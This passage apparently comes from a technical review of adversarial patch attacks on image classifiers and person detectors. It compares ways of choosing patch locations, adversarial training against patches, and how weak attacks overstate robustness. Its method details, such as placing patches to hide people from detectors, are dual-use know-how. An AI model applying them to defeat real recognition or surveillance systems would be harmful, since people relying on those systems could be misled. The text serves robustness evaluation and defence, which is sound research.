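Aligning the block with the tiles appears to matter more than the choice of tile. When a 16 × 16 patch was placed at a random position across tile boundaries, the attack's success rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. This drop is several times the gain from using attention to choose the tile in *Patch-Fool*, although the training and attack settings differ. A two-pixel trial shift would break the alignment, so on a transformer the block should move by whole tiles.

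### PatchMap: measuring every location

PatchMap is a set of measurements by Kimhi and colleagues of ready-made patches on ResNet-50. According to the published version, it covers 2,000 ImageNet validation photographs, two patches (“Plate” and “Guitar”) and three sizes. Each combination has 112 × 112 positions, which makes 150,528,000 placements in total.

In the preprint, Kimhi and colleagues describe 50,000 photographs and ten patches instead, and parts of the published text still give those numbers. Both versions give the number of forward passes as 100, 110 and 150 million in different places. The smaller set of photographs explains most of this discrepancy. Leaving out placements that extend beyond the frame reduces 150.5 million to about 118 million, close to the 110 million passes they say they ran. Both versions also say that a 10 × 10 patch covers about 2% of the image, but it covers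 100 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.2%.

Kimhi and colleagues compare random placement with placement guided by DeepLab-v3+, a segmentation model that labels each pixel as part of an object or as background. Guided placement puts the patch where it covers the most object pixels, without access to the attacked model. With the 50 × 50 “Plate” patch on ResNet-50, it succeeded on 46% of images, compared with 39% for random placement and 84% for the best location.

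The guide therefore raised the success rate over a random location by only 7 percentage points, while the best location would have raised it by 45. On about 38% of images, a working location existed but the guide did not select it. Working locations are common on vulnerable images. If a random location works 39% of the time over all images, and 84% of images have at least one working location, then an average of 46% of locations work on those vulnerable images.

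Testing a few locations could therefore help more than improving a single guess. If the share of working locations were the same on every vulnerable image, two random tries would succeed on 60% of all images and five on 80%. The shares surely vary, which makes extra tries less productive. If 90% of locations worked on half of the vulnerable images and 2% on the other half, two tries would succeed on only 43% of all images and 30 tries on 61%. Even then, 30 random tries would do better than the guide's single guess.

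The 84% may come from only 50 images, which would give it a standard error of about 5 points. Kimhi and colleagues report the same 84% for “Plate” and 94% for “Guitar” in a 50-image pilot and in their main results, so the main table may repeat the pilot. The comparison may also mix different sets of images. The model's probability for the true class falls by an average of 0.62 at the worst location and 0.63 at a random one, which can't happen on the same images. However, a difference in images would not easily explain a gap of 38 points.

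They also report that the guide improves on random or fixed placement by 8 to 13 points. In their tables, it gained only 2 to 7 points over random placement, and the larger gains were over fixed positions.

PatchMap doesn't test gradient scores, so they might work better or worse than its segmentation guide. Its segmentation model can label only 20 kinds of object, so it probably labels many ImageNet objects, such as teapots, as background. Kimhi and colleagues also found that only some parts of a large object, such as a dog's head, matter much. A gradient from the attacked model can in principle pick out those parts, while a segmentation map gives every part of the dog the same label.

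An attacker who optimised a new fill at each location would probably find more working locations on each image than PatchMap records, so a single guess would succeed more often. The best location could also change. The measurements apply most directly to someone who already has a printed sticker and must decide where to put it.

### Evolving position, shape and number together

*IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) searches for the position, shape, number and content of patches without using gradients. The attack starts with differential evolution, which keeps a set of candidate solutions, builds new ones from the differences between existing ones, and keeps a new one if it does better. Each candidate includes a mask and a fill in compressed form, which leaves fewer numbers to search. An evolutionary strategy then refines the fill. The attack also merges neighbouring changed regions into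 connected patches of irregular shape, so that someone could print them.

This search evolves each location together with its fill, and masked gradients can't misdirect it. Yang and colleagues report that the attack significantly outperforms several earlier ones, and they credit the joint search. But a white-box attacker gives up a lot by using it, because one backward pass gives a direction of improvement for every value in the fill, while an evolutionary search has to find such directions from measured results alone. The method makes most sense when gradients are unavailable or masked, or when free choice of shape and number leaves too many combinations for a shortlist.

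### Costs and typical failures

An attacker can also combine these methods, because re-ranking works the same way wherever the candidates come from. Testing ten blocks from the input gradient, ten from an internal map and ten chosen at random would take only 30 forward passes. The compute figures below exclude optimising the fill, except for evolutionary search, which chooses the location and optimises the fill together.

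| Method | Cost | Information needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient shortlist with tests | 1 forward and 1 backward pass, then C forward passes | Weights | Good blocks with low gradient scores never reach the tests |
| Trial shifts | 4 forward passes per fill update, or 1 with a random direction | Measured loss, plus weights to optimise the fill | The block stops at a local best, or its fill stops working when moved |
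| Class-activation map and texture | 1 forward pass and part of a backward pass | Weights, or a similar model | The map is coarse and the top block goes untested |
| Attention score | 1 forward pass | Attention weights of a transformer | The gain over a random tile is small and depends on the layer |
| Segmentation map | 1 forward pass of another model | The image only | The patch covers the object but misses the part that matters |
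| Sweep with a finished patch | 7,744 forward passes for a 50 × 50 patch at a stride of 2 | The model's output | The best location may change with a new fill |
| Evolutionary search | Many forward passes | The model's output | The search runs out of passes before it finds a good combination |

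## Effects on adversarial training and on robustness tests

Defenders run the same location searches as attackers. Adversarial training should minimise the average, over the training images, of the highest loss that any permitted block and fill can cause on each image. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so the defender uses the highest loss that an attack finds. If the attack keeps missing the worst positions, the model trains on easier cases than the ones it should learn to resist.

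Missed positions also make a test overstate a model's robustness. Suppose a model classifies every unmodified test image correctly, but 40% of the images contain a block where a perturbation would fool it. If the search finds such a block in only half of those images, the measured accuracy is 80%, although the accuracy against the best attack is 60%.

### Models that resist only a weak search

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, report an extreme case of training against a weak search. Their attack changed up to 20 scattered pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and took only one gradient step. After training on it, the model classified 90.4% of images correctly under the same attack and 0.0% under Sparse-AutoAttack, a set of stronger attacks. The model was less accurate on unmodified images (77.5%) than under the one-step attack,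 so it had probably learned to use the perturbation as a clue to the true class.

Zhong and colleagues scaled down the changes in stages to test whether their size was to blame. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%. The stronger attacks also chose substantially different pixels, so the researchers blame the locations of the changes. Training with 20 steps per attack raised accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack to 36.2%.

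Blocks may be less prone to this failure because there are far fewer positions to miss. An 8 × 8 block fits into a 32 × 32 image at 625 positions, while 20 pixels can be chosen in more than 10⁴¹ ways. Taking more steps in the training attack doesn't always prevent the failure. Croce and Hein trained a model on a ten-step attack with a limit on the total absolute change. The model resisted that attack even on test images but failed completely against their own attack with 100 steps. Training on ten steps of their attack avoided the problem.

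### Training on rectangular occlusions

Wu and colleagues trained models on their rectangular occlusion attack and called the defence DOA, for "defense against occlusion attacks". They trained some models on rectangles placed by an exhaustive search with a grey rectangle, and others on rectangles placed using the gradient shortlist. PGD then optimised the pixels inside each rectangle. The face models recognised ten people, and the sign models recognised 16 types of traffic sign.

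One test used 40 photographs of stop signs. The attack optimised the pixels inside a fixed set of stickers for up to 1,000 iterations, which left an ordinary model with 25% accuracy. Accuracy was 42.5% with adversarial training on small changes to every pixel and 62.5% with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input. DOA reached 84% with the gradient shortlist and 90.5% with exhaustive search.

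The gap between the two searches amounts to 2.6 signs. (The fractions suggest that the figures are averages over several runs.) Each figure also comes from the best of several training settings. The full set of results under 1,000 iterations looks less decisive:

| Rectangle and PGD steps in training | Exhaustive search | Gradient shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 7 steps | 85% | 79.5% |
| 7 × 7, 20 steps | 79% | 83% |
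| 7 × 7, 30 steps | 90.5% | 84% |
| 7 × 7, 50 steps | 88.5% | 81.5% |
| 10 × 5, 7 steps | 71% | 78% |
| 10 × 5, 20 steps | 85% | 80.5% |
| 10 × 5, 30 steps | 82.5% | 81% |
| 10 × 5, 50 steps | 73.5% | 81.5% |
| Average | 81.9% | 81.1% |

Exhaustive search does better in five of the eight comparisons, and the averages differ by less than a point. Its results vary more across training settings, so its best result is higher. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, which here affects the choice of training settings rather than the choice of blocks.

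The difference in accuracy is more consistent on unattacked signs. In all eight settings, the model trained with the gradient shortlist was more accurate on the 1,148 validation images, by 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In the pair of models with the best results against stickers, accuracy was 95.8% with the gradient shortlist and 92.5% with exhaustive search. Exhaustive search may place more rectangles over the parts that identify a sign, which would make the training images harder and somewhat reduce accuracy on unattacked signs.

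### The reversal on faces

On faces, Wu and colleagues tested the models with square patches of several sizes, each designed to work on many images and pasted at random positions. These are the accuracies after training with 50 PGD steps:

| Patch area | 100 × 50, exhaustive | 100 × 50, gradient | 70 × 70, exhaustive | 70 × 70, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
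| 15% | 97.2% | 87.4% | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 81.2% | 57.5% | 63.2% | 92.2% |
| 25% | 24.2% | 24.6% | 44.1% | 31.3% |

When the test patch covers 10% of the image, about the size of the training rectangles, all four models are within 1.5 points of each other. Large gaps appear only when the patch is bigger than the training rectangles. At 20%, exhaustive search leads by 24 points for one rectangle shape and trails by 29 for the other.

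The test used several hundred images, far too many for gaps this large to come from chance in the choice of images. But Wu and colleagues designed each patch from only 27 images, and they report no repeated training runs for these models. A different patch or training run might have shifted a whole column of results. Exhaustive search looks well worth its computation in the 100 × 50 results alone, but not in the 70 × 70 results at 20%.

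These figures measure the trained models and are weak evidence of which search is the stronger attack. Comparing attack strength requires running both searches against the same model. Li and Ji did this and found gaps of at most 2.2 points.

Comparing the sign models only by their accuracy under attack would also be misleading, because the difference came from their accuracy on clean images. After training with 7 × 7 rectangles and 50 PGD steps, the gradient model had 78.9% accuracy under patches covering 15% of the image, and the exhaustive model had 71.0%. Without any patch, they had 94.7% and 87.1%, so the attack lowered the accuracy of both by about 16 points.

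None of these tests searched for a location. The spectacle frames and stickers had fixed positions and the patches had random ones, so the results don't show how well DOA holds up against an attacker who picks the worst position. Wu and colleagues could have tested this by running their own exhaustive attack on the finished models.

DOA gives little protection against other kinds of attack. When the attacker could change every pixel of a face by 4/255, the four DOA models in the table were 0.4% to 3.4% accurate, compared with 1.7% for the ordinary model. Training on small changes didn't help much against patches either. When Kimhi and colleagues pasted a ready-made 50 × 50 patch at random positions, it succeeded on 36% of images against a ResNet-50 trained that way and 39% against a standard one.

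### Training on location-optimised patches

Rao and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on images with 8 × 8 patches, using 25 attack steps per image. They compared a fixed position, random positions, and random starting positions followed by trial shifts. Their final test ran the attack from 33 starts on each image and counted an error if any run succeeded. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and lower is better. The attack in the last two columns tried shifts in all four directions.

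| Patches in training | CIFAR-10, no attack | GTSRB, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | GTSRB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 2.7% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Fixed position | 10.1% | 2.1% | 85.1% | 93.9% |
| Random position | 9.1% | 2.1% | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| Shifts in one random direction | 8.7% | 2.4% | 62.8% | 10.4% |
| Shifts in the best of four directions | 8.8% | 2.7% | 45.1% | 10.6% |

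Searching for the patch location during training cut the error under attack from 63.3% to 45.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.4% to about 10.5% on GTSRB. Error on unattacked images hardly changed, whereas in Wu and colleagues' experiments accuracy on unattacked traffic signs fell by several percentage points. Rao and colleagues left half of each training batch unmodified and kept patches out of the centre of the image, and either choice could explain the difference.

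Testing a model only at the patch position used in training can greatly overstate its robustness. On GTSRB, the model trained with a fixed position had an error of 3.0% when the test patch sat in the same corner as in training and 93.9% when the attacker could search for a position.

The location search also uses computation that could go into optimising the fill. Training with 50 steps at a random position takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes per image. Training with 25 steps and four trial shifts takes more computation, with 125 forward and 25 backward passes. The 50-step model still had lower error on CIFAR-10 (35.7% against 45.1%), but it had higher error on GTSRB (20.0% against 10.6%).

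It isn't clear in general whether a defender should spend extra passes on the position or on the fill. On GTSRB, doubling the steps at random positions even raised the error from 16.4% to 20.0%. That increase may be variation between training runs, in which case differences of a few points in these tables mean little.

### How weak tests overstate robustness

Rao and colleagues also varied the strength of the test by changing only the number of attack iterations. They attacked the CIFAR-10 model trained on random positions, using patches at random positions and three starts per image.

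| Attack iterations | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 16.4% | 16.7% | 16.8% | 18.1% | 37.9% | 57.2% |

A tester who went from 10 iterations to 50 would have seen almost no change and might have concluded that the attack had converged. The error was still rising steeply between 500 and 1,000 iterations, so even 57.2% is probably an underestimate. Extra restarts helped less than longer runs. Thirty starts of 100 iterations take the same 3,000 steps as three starts of 1,000, but they produced an error of only 33.0%.

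Rao and colleagues object that Wu and colleagues tested DOA with universal patches, which must work on many images and are weaker than patches made for a single image. On Rao and colleagues' most robust CIFAR-10 model, a universal patch aimed at one class gave an error of 9.1%, about the same as with no attack, while patches made for each image gave 45.1%. The objection applies to the face results in the table above but not to the stop signs, where the attack fitted the stickers to each image.

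The attack by Rao and colleagues is not the strongest. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 model on 5 × 5 patches and measured its accuracy at 73.1% under that attack and 55.9% under an ensemble of attacks. On 500 larger photographs with 14 × 14 patches, a second model's accuracy was 73.0% under the first attack and 39.6% under the ensemble. Using only the weaker attack would have overstated accuracy by 17 percentage points for the first model and 33 for the second.

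Almost all of the ensemble's advantage came from one version of Sparse-PGD, which on its own reduced the accuracies to 56.0% and 41.2%. To move the block, this attack computes a new gradient at the attacked image at every step, rather than relying on a single gradient from the unchanged image. It uses this gradient and the current fill to compute something close to the signed block score for each position, then adds the result to that position's running total. The block moves to the position with the highest total, so it can jump across the image. If the block stays in one place for three steps without success, the attack draws new random totals.

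Gradients alone were much less reliable for scattered pixels. A CIFAR-10 model that Zhong and Liu trained with Sparse-PGD kept at least 75.3% accuracy under both versions of that attack, but only 36.2% under the random search from *Sparse-RS*. They attribute this to gradient masking. Tests of models trained on gradient-chosen locations should therefore include at least one search that uses no gradients.

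### PBCAT: gradient selection without tests

In *PBCAT*, Li and colleagues train object detectors by attacking about half the objects with randomly placed patches. They divide each patch into 64 parts and choose half of them by average gradient norm, without testing the choice with the model. They also add faint noise to the whole image. One backward pass updates both the attack and the model's weights.

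They tested the detectors with three attacks that hide people. AdvPatch puts a patch on each person, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover the person's clothes with a pattern. The scores are average precision (out of 100, higher is better), which penalizes both missed people and false detections. All the training methods in the table include the faint noise.

| Parts of the patch used in training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
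|---|---|---|---|
| Whole patch | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random half | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Top 30% by gradient | 51.3 | 43.7 | 52.6 |
| Top 50% by gradient | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |
| Top 70% by gradient | 63.0 | 19.0 | 43.7 |

Choosing half the parts by gradient gave the best score against every attack. Against AdvPatch, it beat a random half by 18.6 points but the whole patch by only 4.8, so the comparison with random selection may overstate how useful the gradient is.

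The scores don't change smoothly with the share of parts. Against AdvPatch, they rise from 51.3 to 77.6, fall to 63.0, then rise to 72.8 for the whole patch. One half may be a real optimum, but training runs may also vary a lot, and Li and colleagues report no repeated runs. For the main model under AdvTexture, they report 63.3 in some tables and 60.2 in others, a difference too small to change the ranking.

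These experiments support using the gradient to choose where to perturb images during training. Testing candidate locations by their actual loss might still help, since Li and colleagues never trained a detector with locations chosen that way. The three attacks also don't search for the worst position on a person.

The conditions also favoured gradient scores. In the main experiments, the patch could change each value by at most 64/255, about a quarter of the full range, and the detector started from an adversarially trained network. Both conditions should make the first-order estimate more accurate than it would be for a full-range block on an ordinary model.

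### Why training can tolerate more search errors

Adversarial training attacks the same images many times. If a gradient score led to a particular weak spot on 30% of passes through the data, and the passes were independent, the model would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of training on that spot at least once in ten passes. Some of the wrong choices are useful too, since the model needs to resist perturbed blocks in many places.

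But errors in the gradient score aren't independent. For a face detector that needs only one visible eye, the score for a block over both eyes could be zero every time the image is used in training. Choosing some locations at random during training would guard against this, and *PBCAT* starts each patch at a random place. The one-step attack of Zhong and colleagues is an example of a weak search that a model learned to exploit.

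A defender can check whether the model is adapting to the training attack's search by running a stronger attack on a few hundred held-out images every few epochs. The model is adapting if accuracy rises under the training attack and falls under the stronger one.

If the search in a final test misses the only position that would fool the model, the tester counts the image as robust, and no later visit corrects the mistake. Computation is also less of an obstacle, because the tester attacks each image only once or a few times. On Li and Ji's hardware, exhaustive grey search took only about two minutes longer than the shortlist for 470 faces, so there is little reason to use the shortlist for a test of that size.

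### What a sound test should report

A reader can't judge a model's accuracy under block attacks without knowing which positions the attacker could use. The tester should report the block's size, the grid and its stride, any forbidden regions, and the number of candidates tested per image. If the attack chose candidates by score, the tester should also give the formula, any rule for spacing the candidates out, and the share chosen at random. The report should also state whether the model was trained with the same search, since the fixed-position model of Rao and colleagues looked nearly perfect in a test that matched its training.

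If a test uses a grey square as the probe to rank positions and then optimises a fill at one of them, the report should state this and give results for at least one other probe, such as a short PGD run. It should also state whether the final fill was made separately for each image, how many steps and restarts were used, and the accuracy at several attack lengths. The results of Rao and colleagues suggest extending the attack to at least ten times the length at which the accuracy curve first looks flat.

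Testers also need to repeat random searches with different seeds. *Sparse-RS* reports results for its 20 × 20 patch attack over five seeds, with a success rate of 79.5% on a ResNet and a spread of 1.4 points. Kimhi and colleagues plan to give 95% intervals by resampling the test images 1,000 times, but their tables don't include any. Such intervals account only for chance in which images are chosen. To compare two training methods, a tester needs several models trained with each. Otherwise, a reversal like the one on faces will be impossible to interpret.

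The most informative addition to a robustness test is an exhaustive search, with PGD run at every position, on a sample of images. The sample only needs to include images that survived the faster attack, because the others already count as errors. Suppose 800 of 1,000 images survive, and the exhaustive search fools the model on 10 of 100 survivors drawn at random. The estimated accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. Trying a grey square at every position and running PGD only at the best one would take far less time, but it would check only the shortlist of positions, not whether the grey square picks the best position for PGD.

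If the exhaustive search breaks none of the 100 survivors, the faster attack could still be missing up to about 3% of survivors in general, at the same level of confidence. This bound applies only to the grid, fill limits and number of PGD steps that the exhaustive search used.
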